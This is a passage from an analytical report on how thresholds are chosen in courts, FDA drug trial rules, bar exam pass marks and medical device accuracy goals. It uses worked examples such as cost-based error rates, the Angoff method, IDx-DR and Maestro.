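The Supreme Court has never set a fixed number of standard deviations as the rule in discrimination cases. In *Watson*, the 1988 case in which it discussed the four-fifths rule, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for four justices that no particular number settles whether an employee has made an initial case. The Court has accepted significance tests as evidence and given a rough idea of what statisticians consider unusual, but it has not justified 5 percent as the right balance between wrongly suspecting an employer and missing discrimination.

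### One drug trial or two

The conventional 5 percent test in a drug trial is two-sided, so its errors are split evenly between drugs that look better than they are and drugs that look worse. Only the first kind of error can lead a regulator to approve a useless drug, so the error rate that matters is 2.5 percent. ICH E9, a 1998 international guideline on trial statistics, recommends this one-sided figure by halving the conventional one rather than deriving it from the harm a useless drug would do.

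For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wanted two successful trials, a standard that BioPharma Dive dates to the 1960s. Requiring a second trial lowers the false positive rate far more than any plausible adjustment of the 5 percent level would. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.0625 percent chance of passing two, or about 6 in 10,000 instead of 250. The requirement also increases false negatives, because an effective drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial has only an 81 percent chance of passing both.

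In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally accept one adequate and well-controlled study combined with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from a related disease. The agency may still ask for more if the drug's mechanism is unclear, if the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome, or if the trial was flawed. Prasad and Makary argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of whether they would work, but that researchers now understand a drug's biology much better before the main trial. They also pointed out that a second trial does not help if both use a poor comparison treatment.

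Their argument is partly about base rates, although they gave no figures. Suppose that 1 in 10 drugs entering a final trial works, and that the trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. About 20 percent of the drugs that pass one trial would be ineffective, compared with 0.7 percent of those that pass two. If half of all candidates work, the figures are 2.7 percent and less than 0.1 percent. Whether one trial is enough therefore depends on how well companies choose their candidates and how many ineffective ones the confirmatory evidence identifies.

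The number of trials required for approval also affects which drugs a company will test. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. At $30 million and a 2.5 percent chance of success, testing an ineffective drug is profitable on average if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the company needs two successes and runs the second trial only after passing the first, approval has to be worth more than about $49 billion.

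The announcement changed practice less than it might seem. Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on a single study. But the announcement changed what companies can expect. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

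The FDA followed the article with a revised draft guidance in June that also favours single trials, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The guidance was still a draft in early December. By then Prasad and Makary, who wrote the article, had both left their posts, and the agency was on its second acting commissioner since Makary's resignation in May, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but it asks for statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", as Clinical Supply Leader notes. This stricter standard provides some of the protection a second trial would give. Prasad and Makary did not propose a stricter significance level for a single trial.

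The FDA is also opening drug approval to Bayesian statistics, which combine trial results with earlier information to give a probability that the drug works. The agency published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 but held off on doing the same for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on using them in the main analysis of a drug's effectiveness and safety. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the way the draft treats the starting probability, or prior, as information from before the study instead of a personal belief.

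Fisher's 5 percent level can remain in use after this change. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first design method in the draft is "Calibration to Type I Error Rate". Under this method, designers set the required probability of benefit by checking how often an ineffective drug would pass. If they allow a 2.5 percent error rate and use a prior that contains almost no information, a simple trial has to show a 97.5 percent probability of benefit, which amounts to the old test.

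### Calculating an error rate from the harms

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies the cost-ratio rule to drug trials. Instead of using the conventional 5 percent level, it calculates the error rate that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the steps.

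The model covers one trial with n patients on the drug and n on a placebo or existing treatment. The drug either has harmful side effects and no benefit, or improves the average outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation. Before the trial, each possibility has a 50 percent probability.

The next step is to put a cost on each error, counting harm to health and leaving out money. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the severity of a condition as

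severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the condition),

where the years are weighted by how disabling the condition is. They took the figures from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. The cost per patient of approving an ineffective drug, c₁, is the severity of the side effects of medical treatment in general, which comes to 0.07. The cost of rejecting an effective drug, c₂, is the severity of the disease itself. This is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which has better treatments. Wrongly rejecting a drug is thus about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one for pancreatic cancer, and about 0.7 times as bad for prostate cancer.

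The trial has costs too. Patients who take an ineffective drug suffer its side effects, and a larger trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. For a disease with N patients, the expected cost is

½ × [c₁ × N × P(approve if ineffective) + c₁ × n] + ½ × [c₂ × N × P(reject if effective) + 0.00004 × c₂ × N × n].

The last term is the cost of delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo then found the trial size and the cut-off that together make this total as small as possible. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. It averages 0 for an ineffective drug and m = √(n/128) for an effective one. For a given n, the best cut-off is

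m/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/m.

If the two errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. If rejecting a good drug is worse, the cut-off moves down. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients per group, so m is 2.83, and the cut-off is 0.59 instead of the conventional 1.96. At that cut-off, an ineffective drug would pass 27.9 percent of the time.

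| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best rate is above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

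The same method can also start with an error rate and work out which judgment of harms would justify it. In a trial large enough to detect an effective drug 90 percent of the time, a 2.5 percent error rate is best only if wrongly approving a drug is about three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. That ratio might suit a mild illness, but it is hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year or two.

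### How far the answer depends on the costs

The result depends on uncertain inputs. The largest problem is c₂, which counts the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it. Few drugs do, and the model assumes only a small effect. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The 51.2 percent figure comes from Montazerhodjat and Lo, and the other new figures follow from their formulas.

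| Assumption | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| 60 percent chance beforehand that the drug works | 51.2% | 1.9% |
| Conventional trial of 1,345 patients per group | about 18% | about 4% |
| An effective drug removes a tenth of the burden | about 3.6% | about 0.1% |

If a drug would remove a tenth of the harm of pancreatic cancer, the best error rate is close to the FDA's conventional 2.5 percent, which the original results seemed to discredit. For prostate cancer, the original model gives a rate stricter than 2.5 percent partly because it also makes the trial much larger. With a trial of conventional size, the best rate is more lenient than the FDA's.

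The comparison with 2.5 percent also assumes a single trial. The FDA's older standard was two trials, with a combined false positive rate of 0.06 percent. That was stricter than the model recommends even for prostate cancer. UCLA Anderson Review describes a different cost model that gives 6.3 percent for HIV drugs, more than twice the figure in the first table.

Under every assumption in the table, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer is many times the rate for prostate cancer, or at least four times with a trial of conventional size. The case for setting different thresholds for different diseases is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular number. The thresholds would also need updating as treatments improve, because missing the next effective drug then does less harm and the best error rate falls. Isakov and colleagues described pancreatic cancer as having no existing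 therapies, but the FDA has since approved a drug that nearly doubled median survival compared with chemotherapy in patients with advanced disease, according to Dana-Farber's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*.

### A stricter level or a justified one

Scientists have had a similar argument about research in general, after repeat experiments failed to confirm many published findings. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the standard level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". They calculated that if there is one true effect for every ten false hypotheses, at least a third of significant findings at the 0.05 level are false positives, even if studies detect every true effect. At 0.005, the share can fall to about 5 percent, but studies would need about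 70 percent more participants to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect.

This is a better argument than convenience, and another person can repeat it. But it gives 0.005 only if one accepts those odds and considers 5 percent false findings tolerable. The paper acknowledges that the right level depends on the field and on how harmful each kind of error is. The new level equals 2.81 standard deviations, which is still within the Supreme Court's "two or three".

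Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), alpha being the statistician's name for the significance level. They saw no reason to replace one universal number with another, and worried that larger samples would leave less money for repeating studies. They wanted researchers to choose and explain a level for each study before collecting data. The calculation by Isakov and colleagues shows what such an explanation could look like.

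The obvious objection is that people with an interest in the result would choose the level. A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.04 can find a reason why 0.05 was appropriate. Committing to a level in advance prevents that, but a drug company could still argue before its trial that rejecting an effective drug would be a disaster. Such an argument could change the level substantially. In the figures above, changing one assumption about benefit raised the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 3.6 to 27.9 percent.

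Montazerhodjat and Lo would have patients, doctors and companies advise on the costs but leave approval decisions to the FDA, so that no party could exploit the process. The agency could also publish a significance level for each disease before any company applied. That would keep much of the predictability of a fixed number, but it would give companies a reason to define the disease they are treating as narrowly and severely as they could.

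## Pass marks in professional exams

Examiners who license lawyers, doctors and other professionals choose a pass mark through a formal procedure that researchers have studied since the 1970s. Experts imagine the weakest candidate who should still pass, and examiners convert the experts' judgments about that candidate into a pass mark. If expert panels can set a well-founded threshold anywhere, they should be able to do it here, because they know the work and can read every question.

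### The Angoff method

A widely used procedure takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Angoff's instructions, which Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, quotes, ask each judge to picture a "minimally acceptable person" and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. Adding up one judge's probabilities gives the score that judge expects from such a person. The pass mark is the average of these scores across all the judges. Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

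| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Expected score | 3.50 | 2.80 | 3.60 | 3.30 |

The pass mark is 3.3 out of 5, so a candidate needs four correct answers. If Judge B had decided alone, three would have been enough. On a 200-question exam, the same proportions would give a pass mark of 132, but Judge B alone would have set it at 112 and Judge C at 144.

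Quadrupling the number of judges would halve the random error in their average, but it would not remove a mistake they all make. For example, experienced professionals may overestimate what beginners know. Brian Chapman of Monash University argues that academics cannot accurately predict how borderline medical students will perform. Chapman also thinks that the change in wording from "minimally acceptable" to "borderline" has led judges to predict how a group of weak students will do instead of deciding what a candidate ought to know.

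The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam most US states use to license lawyers, used a version of the method at a workshop in May 2025 to prepare for its new NextGen exam. According to Schwartz (2025), who runs NCBE's psychometrics department, the 84 panellists included lawyers, judges and law teachers. They first agreed on what a "minimally qualified candidate" could do. This person would know the core legal concepts and write at a functional level, but might need help with complex analysis. The panellists then rated the multiple-choice questions, discussed their ratings and rated the questions again.

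For the written questions, the panellists judged real candidates' answers. More than 2,000 people had taken a trial version of the exam, and each panellist picked two answers per question that seemed just good enough to pass, without knowing the graders' marks. If the graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question would lie between the two. With this method, panellists don't have to predict how an imaginary candidate will perform, but they still have to decide what standard is high enough to pass.

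### How far judges and methods agree

In a 1976 experiment that Glass recounts, Andrews and Hecht had eight judges set the pass mark for a 180-question certification exam twice, using a different method each time. Under Ebel's method, judges sort questions by relevance and difficulty and say what share of each group a barely qualified person should get right. Under Nedelsky's, they cross out the wrong answers that a barely passing student should be able to reject and assume that the student guesses among the rest. Ebel's method gave a pass mark of 69 percent, and Nedelsky's gave 46 percent.

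Assuming that the average candidate would answer half the questions correctly, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63 percent at the lower one. If the average were 70 percent, with the same spread, the figures would be about 53 and 97 percent, so the choice of method would still determine whether more than four in ten candidates passed. One likely cause of the gap is that Nedelsky's method allows only a few probabilities. On a question with four options, a judge can record 25, 33, 50 or 100 percent, but not 80. Glass considered Angoff's method, which was not one of the two compared, essentially equivalent to Ebel's.

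Judges can also disagree when they all use the same method. In the 1970s, nine judges made more than 5,000 decisions about how many American pupils ought to answer particular social studies questions correctly. They agreed more often than not, but on some questions their answers covered all five available categories. They generally wanted higher success rates than pupils achieved.

Examiners disagree about whether judges should consider actual results. Nedelsky wanted instructors to decide how strict to be before they knew any scores. NCBE had its panellists finish with the Hofstee method, in which judges give the ranges of pass marks and failure rates they would consider reasonable. Schwartz calls these limits "guardrails" against standards that are unintentionally too harsh or too lenient.

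A Florida school district's experience in 1975 shows why such a check is useful. The district replaced its definition of "mentally retarded", an IQ below 75, with a stricter combination of cut-offs, apparently without working out how many pupils would qualify. So many pupils moved into regular classes that the district restored the old definition after a chaotic first month. But if judges adjust a pass mark until the failure rate looks normal, the mark partly reflects the failure rate they are used to.

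Schwartz reports that the panel's ratings were consistent and that all three methods gave similar results. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be, because the same people made all the judgments and had reviewed their earlier results before the last exercise. According to ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam*, two prominent critics complained in November 2025 that NCBE had not released a detailed report like those California and Oregon had published.

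From 1987, California required a score of 1440 out of 2,000 to pass its bar exam. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) traces that score to an older pass mark of 70 percent, which had hardly changed since 1920. In 2017 the state asked 20 experts to sort real written answers into competent and not competent, and their median pass mark was 1439, one point below the existing one. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) reports critics' objections that the study had ignored the multiple-choice part of the exam and given the experts confusing instructions. The state's Supreme Court kept the pass mark at 1440 at the time, then lowered it to 1390 in 2020.

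Even with an agreed pass mark, examiners have to decide how to handle measurement error. After candidates reported disruptions during California's February 2025 bar exam, the State Bar of California (2025) announced that its examiners had recommended a raw pass mark of 534 instead of the 560 their psychometrician had proposed. The difference of two standard errors of measurement gave candidates a margin in their favour, like guarded rejection in OIML's guide.

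### One exam, five pass marks

Most states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which NCBE scores on a scale from 200 to 400, but each chooses its own pass mark. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* (2026) lists the marks for 2025, including a cut that Washington made in December:

| Pass mark | Number of jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 8 | Alabama, Minnesota, Washington |
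| 264 | 1 | Indiana |
| 266 | 12 | New York, Illinois |
| 268 | 1 | Michigan |
| 270 | 19 | Texas, Pennsylvania |

A score of 265 therefore passes in Minnesota but fails in New York. An earlier cut in Washington's pass mark, from 270 to 266, made 32 people who had failed eligible for a licence. The Spokesman-Review reported that one of them had spent five months worrying about work and money before finding a job in Montana, where the pass mark was already 266.

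States began replacing this exam with NextGen in July 2026. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a pass mark from 610 to 620 on a new scale. NCBE says it combined the panel's judgments with a statistical comparison of the two exams, estimated pass rates and policy considerations. The new range matches the old one point for point, with 260 becoming 610 and 270 becoming 620, so every state can keep its existing standard.

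Some states have changed their pass marks within the range. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists Idaho at 616 and Illinois at 620. On NCBE's conversion, Idaho has gone from 270 to 266 and Illinois from 266 to 270. It is hard to see how both could be getting closer to the same level of minimum competence.

Washington State has given the fullest public reasons for changing a pass mark. *In the Matter of the NextGen Bar Exam* (Washington Supreme Court, 2025) explains that the state bar's governors wanted a NextGen mark of 616, equivalent to the old exam's 266. The deans of the state's law schools wanted 610, partly because candidates would not have the study materials available for the old exam. The court chose 610 and lowered the old exam's mark to 260 to match. It also let anyone who had scored 260 to 265 in the state since July 2020 apply for a licence. More than a hundred people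 became eligible, according to an estimate in Adlin (2025), *Wash. Justices Retroactively Lower Bar Exam's Passing Score*.

The deans' point about study materials cannot justify the retroactive part, because the candidates it covers had taken the old exam. Its justification depends on treating old and new candidates alike and on other states' existing acceptance of 260. The order does not estimate how many clients would be harmed at either mark. Results at the new mark are also scarce, because a technology failure led to the cancellation of the July 2026 exam for most Washington candidates (WSBA, *July Bar Exam Update*, 2026).

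### Whether higher marks protect clients

A higher pass mark keeps more people out. Winick and colleagues recalculated the results of 85,727 people who took California's bar exam. About 65,000 of them eventually passed with the pass mark at 1440. Another 8,734 would have passed at 1350, which corresponds to 270 on the Uniform Bar Exam.

The effect differed by race. At a pass mark of 1440, 80.5% of white candidates eventually passed, compared with 53.1% of black candidates, a ratio of 0.66. At 1300, the equivalent of 260, the study's figures imply a ratio of about 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold.

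The evidence on whether higher pass marks protect the public is mixed. Winick and colleagues compared pass marks with complaints, formal charges and disciplinary actions against lawyers in up to 48 jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018, and found no statistically significant relationship. But this kind of comparison could easily miss a real effect, because states investigate lawyers in different ways and with different budgets. The discipline figures also cover lawyers of all ages, many of whom qualified long before the study period, perhaps under a different pass mark.

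Anderson and Muller studied the records of California lawyers and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that a lawyer who had scored 1440 had an 8.8 percent chance of public discipline over a 35-year career, compared with 16.8 percent for a lawyer who had scored 1350. They did not have individual exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from typical admission test results at the lawyer's law school. Graduates of different schools may also do different work for different clients, and Anderson and Muller did not claim that low scores caused the misconduct.

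They did have a useful check in lawyers' discipline records. Lawyers who passed on the first attempt had a discipline rate of about 3.8 percent after 35 years, compared with more than 12 percent for those who needed several attempts. Still, discipline is a poor measure of what the exam tests. Winick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 4 percent of sanctions concerned competence, while 20 percent were for failing to communicate with clients.

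Licensing a lawyer whom the state later disciplines is a false negative, and excluding one who would have had a clean record is a false positive. If Anderson and Muller's estimates were right, the cost rule would support a pass mark of 1440 for someone who thinks a false negative is about 10 times as bad as a false positive, and 1350 for someone who thinks it is about 5 times as bad. Either view is defensible, but a court that picked a ratio would at least have to explain how it weighed the interests of clients against those of candidates and of people who cannot find an affordable lawyer.

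Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied the effect of requiring the exam, using four states that stopped licensing some law graduates without one in the 1980s. Lawyers who had not needed to pass the exam received public sanctions at about the same rate as other lawyers for the first ten years. Small differences appeared after that, and larger but still modest ones after twenty years. If requiring an exam makes only a modest difference, moving the pass mark by a few points probably makes a smaller one. Lawyers with lower exam scores do seem to be disciplined more often, but nobody has shown that a pass mark of 270 protects clients better than one of 260.

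### Glass, Popham and the charge of arbitrariness

Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado, attacked the practice of setting pass marks in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 1978. In an earlier version of the article, he wrote that every attempt to derive a pass mark was "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on "arbitrary premises". He would have objected even if judges had agreed with each other. He argued that skill varies continuously and that there is no level below which nobody can do a job. For any minimum typing speed set for secretaries, someone can find a slower typist who has kept the job. Toxicologists had given up the idea of a "minimal lethal dose" for a similar reason.

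Glass also rejected methods that balance the costs of false positives and false negatives, because somebody still has to set those costs. That objection applies to the cost rule in this report. Unlike a bare pass mark, though, an explicit cost ratio lets people who dislike the result see which judgment to dispute.

Glass wanted educators to judge only whether performance was getting better or worse. He admitted that they would still need a threshold for how large a decline should lead to action, but he expected more agreement about change than about absolute standards.

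James Popham, a leading advocate of tests with fixed standards, replied in the same issue that a pass mark can depend on judgment without being capricious, because people can study the test and the work and give reasons for their choice. According to Dorn's *Cut scores and democracy*, Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued separately that using cut-offs to improve education justified them, whatever their technical faults.

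Glass was right that these methods do not discover an existing boundary. The same judges set pass marks 23 percentage points apart when they used two different methods, and states that use the same exam disagree about who is competent. But the lack of a natural boundary does not make all pass marks equally good, for the reason Holmes gave about legal lines. A licensing system also cannot rely on Glass's alternative, because an examiner has to accept or reject each candidate, and a rise in average scores does not show which candidates should practise. Comparison over time is more useful for deciding whether to move an existing mark. A state could lower its mark slightly and watch what happens, but it would have to wait a long time, because Anderson and Muller found that lawyers were almost never disciplined in their first ten years.

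Popham was right that judgment can be reasoned. An Angoff panel leaves a record that others can check question by question, which is much better than inheriting a 70 percent pass mark from 1920. But the panel's reasons concern what a beginner should know. The method doesn't account for how much harm a bad lawyer does or what the public loses when a good candidate fails, so the pass mark would not be based on harms even if other panels could reproduce it.

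Defending a cut-off as useful requires evidence that it does some good, and for bar exams that evidence is limited. State bars could improve it with records they already hold. Anderson and Muller urged them to match lawyers' individual exam scores with their later disciplinary records before changing a pass mark.

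## Medical devices: performance goals and accuracy limits

The FDA has to make a yes-or-no decision based on a medical device's test results. How good those results must be depends largely on the device's route to market, and the most common route doesn't require anyone to choose a numerical threshold.

### Where each route gets its bar

Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate is therefore the baseline for judging the new device.

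A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo pathway, as The Hospitalist explains, and later products can then use the device as their predicate. High-risk devices, such as new kinds of implant, need premarket approval, and the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

On these two routes, the manufacturer often tests its device against a performance goal, a fixed number used in place of a comparison group. Alternatively, the device has to beat a comparator by a set margin. Somebody has to choose the goal or the margin. Nguyen and Pennello wrote in *DxGoals* (2024) that accuracy goals for diagnostic tests are "often chosen without a clear understanding" of whether they matter clinically.

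### IDx-DR and its two sets of numbers

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR, software used in primary care offices, analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor having to check the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

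*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded those images to provide the correct answers.

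The analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The main published figures, 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, come from a statistical model that corrected the specificity for the study's deliberate recruitment of some patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

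Abràmoff and colleagues compared these results with targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, but the formal test used lower numbers. To succeed, the study had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75 percent and specificity below 77.5 percent, with the same 2.5 percent error rate that drug trials use. In effect, these floors applied to the lower ends of the confidence intervals:

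| Measure | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Target | Floor for the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

If the 85 percent target had applied to the lower end of the interval, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity. Under the formal test, it could have passed by detecting only about 161 of the 198 cases, or 81 percent.

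The two targets were the study's "alternative hypotheses", which are the levels of accuracy that designers assume when they calculate how many patients they need. If p₀ is the floor and p₁ the assumed accuracy, a standard formula for the number of patients is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]².

For an 85 percent chance of success, z is 1.04. With a floor of 75 percent and an assumed sensitivity of 85 percent, n is 149, exactly the number of patients with the disease that the study planned for. If the designers had assumed a sensitivity of 80 percent, they would have needed about 640 such patients. The 85 percent target therefore made the trial affordable, though there may also have been other reasons for choosing it.

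The official explanation fits this reading. The FDA's decision summary, republished by the software consultancy Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, attributes the targets to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Abràmoff and colleagues use almost the same words. Neither document explains what the regulatory requirements were based on, or why the floors were 75 and 77.5 percent.

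The 75 percent floor may be based on human performance. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by examining patients' eyes directly. The floor is just above the highest of these results, but neither document mentions this connection.

The FDA considered the harm from each kind of error. A missed case may delay treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next screening is another chance to find it. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway. The cost rule requires this information, but the FDA used it to judge the finished results, not to calculate a pass mark.

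### Working back from an acceptable risk

The FDA has since published a tool that can do such a calculation. FDA's *DxGoals* (2025) starts with the share of patients who have a condition and the risk that doctors would accept after a test result, and works back to the accuracy the test needs. It relies on the fact that a test result multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor:

- after a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity;
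- after a positive result, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

One of its examples is a skin test for people whose medical records list a penicillin allergy. About 5.1 percent of them would actually react to amoxicillin, a related drug. Suppose doctors would give the drug if a negative test reduced the risk to 0.5 percent. A negative result would then have to lower the odds of a reaction from 0.0537 to 0.0050, which means multiplying them by a factor below 0.094. A test with 95 percent sensitivity and 54 percent specificity would meet that limit.

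A published proposal for an ovarian cancer blood test would accept up to ten operations for each cancer found, so at least 10 percent of women who test positive should have cancer. About 0.16 percent of women aged 40 to 64 develop the disease each year, so a positive result must multiply the odds of cancer by about 70. A test that detects 70 percent of cancers therefore needs a specificity of 99 percent, meaning that only 1 percent of women without cancer test positive. If the aim is to minimize expected harm, operating at a 10 percent chance of cancer means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

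Even when everyone agrees on the risks, the form of the goal can determine whether a test passes. In an example about cervical cancer screening, a test for the human papillomavirus gives a positive result in 32 of 35 women with serious disease and 597 of 1,572 women (38 percent) without it. The test meets the goals for both factors. But some evaluators prefer separate limits for sensitivity and specificity. The limits based on the same risks allow false positives in only 33.2 percent of women without serious disease, so the test would fail.

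The same arithmetic gives a meaning to IDx-DR's numbers. Among the 500 trial participants recruited without special targeting, 97 had the disease, or 19.4 percent. If 1,000 such people took a test, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Accuracy | Cases missed | False alarms | Risk of disease after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR's floors (75% and 77.5%) | 49 | 181 | 7.2% |
| IDx-DR's targets (85% and 82.5%) | 29 | 141 | 4.2% |
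| IDx-DR's results (87.2% and 90.7%) | 25 | 75 | 3.3% |

A regulator could have started with the last column and chosen an acceptable remaining risk. With specificity at 82.5 percent, a risk of 5 percent would require a sensitivity of about 82 percent, and a risk of 2 percent would require about 93 percent. Somebody would still have to choose between 5 and 2 percent, but doctors and patients can discuss that choice more easily than a sensitivity figure. The FDA has not evaluated whether the tool suits any particular device, and manufacturers do not have to use it.

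### What later eye tests had to meet

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also wrote rules for future devices of the same type. These require manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but set no minimum for either.

A competitor, AEYE-DS, came to market in 2022 by showing equivalence to IDx-DR. According to the FDA documents in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, its performance goals were 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity, which were 7 and 9.5 points higher than the floors for IDx-DR. Both goals applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. The documents do not explain the goals, but they match the lower ends of the intervals in the FDA's summary of the IDx-DR trial, 81.9 and 86.9 percent, rounded to whole numbers.

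If that is where the goals came from, the first product's results became the second product's pass mark. Setting goals this way raises the pass mark as products improve, but it also makes the pass mark depend on the size of the earlier trial. If the IDx-DR trial had enrolled four times as many people and found the same accuracy, its intervals would have been half as wide, with lower ends of about 85 and 88 percent.

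AEYE-DS passed narrowly. In the study's main analysis, which used one photograph of each eye, it detected 53 of 57 cases, for a sensitivity of 93 percent. The lower end of the confidence interval was 83.3 percent. With one more missed case, it would have been about 81 percent, below the goal. Specificity was 91.4 percent, with a lower end of 88.2 percent. With two photographs of each eye, the software found one more case but raised more false alarms, and the lower end for specificity fell to 85.2 percent, below the goal.

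Other clearances seem to have had no numerical pass mark. Innolitics found no stated minimum in the clearance document for an updated version of IDx-DR. The updated version had a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent, compared with 87.4 and 89.5 percent for the original, and the document cites these similar results as support for equivalence.

The definition of the disease can matter more than any of these differences between pass marks. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with three retinal specialists. The software's sensitivity was 91 percent when the specialists used one set of grading criteria and 68 percent when they used another. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the analysis included patients for whom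 the system had given no result because their photographs were unreadable. The FDA's main accuracy figures left such patients out, although the labelling includes instructions to retest or refer them.

### Maestro and the ten-point margin

Maestro is an implant for people with severe obesity. It sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve near the stomach to try to make the patient feel full sooner. The manufacturer, EnteroMedics, needed premarket approval, and its main trial compared the implant with a sham device that delivered no current.

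The metric was the percentage of excess weight that patients lost in 12 months. Excess weight is how much more a patient weighs than they would at a body mass index of 25. As FDA (2014) explained to its advisory panel, the Maestro group had to lose at least 10 percentage points more than the sham group. At least 55 percent of Maestro patients also had to lose a fifth of their excess weight, and at least 45 percent had to lose a quarter. For safety, the rate of serious complications related to the device or its implantation had to be below 15 percent.

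| Goal | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points better than sham | 8.5 points (interval 3.1 to 13.9) | No |
| 55% of patients lose a fifth of excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| 45% of patients lose a quarter of excess weight | 38.3% | No |
| Serious complications below 15% | 3.7% (interval 1.4 to 7.9) | Yes |

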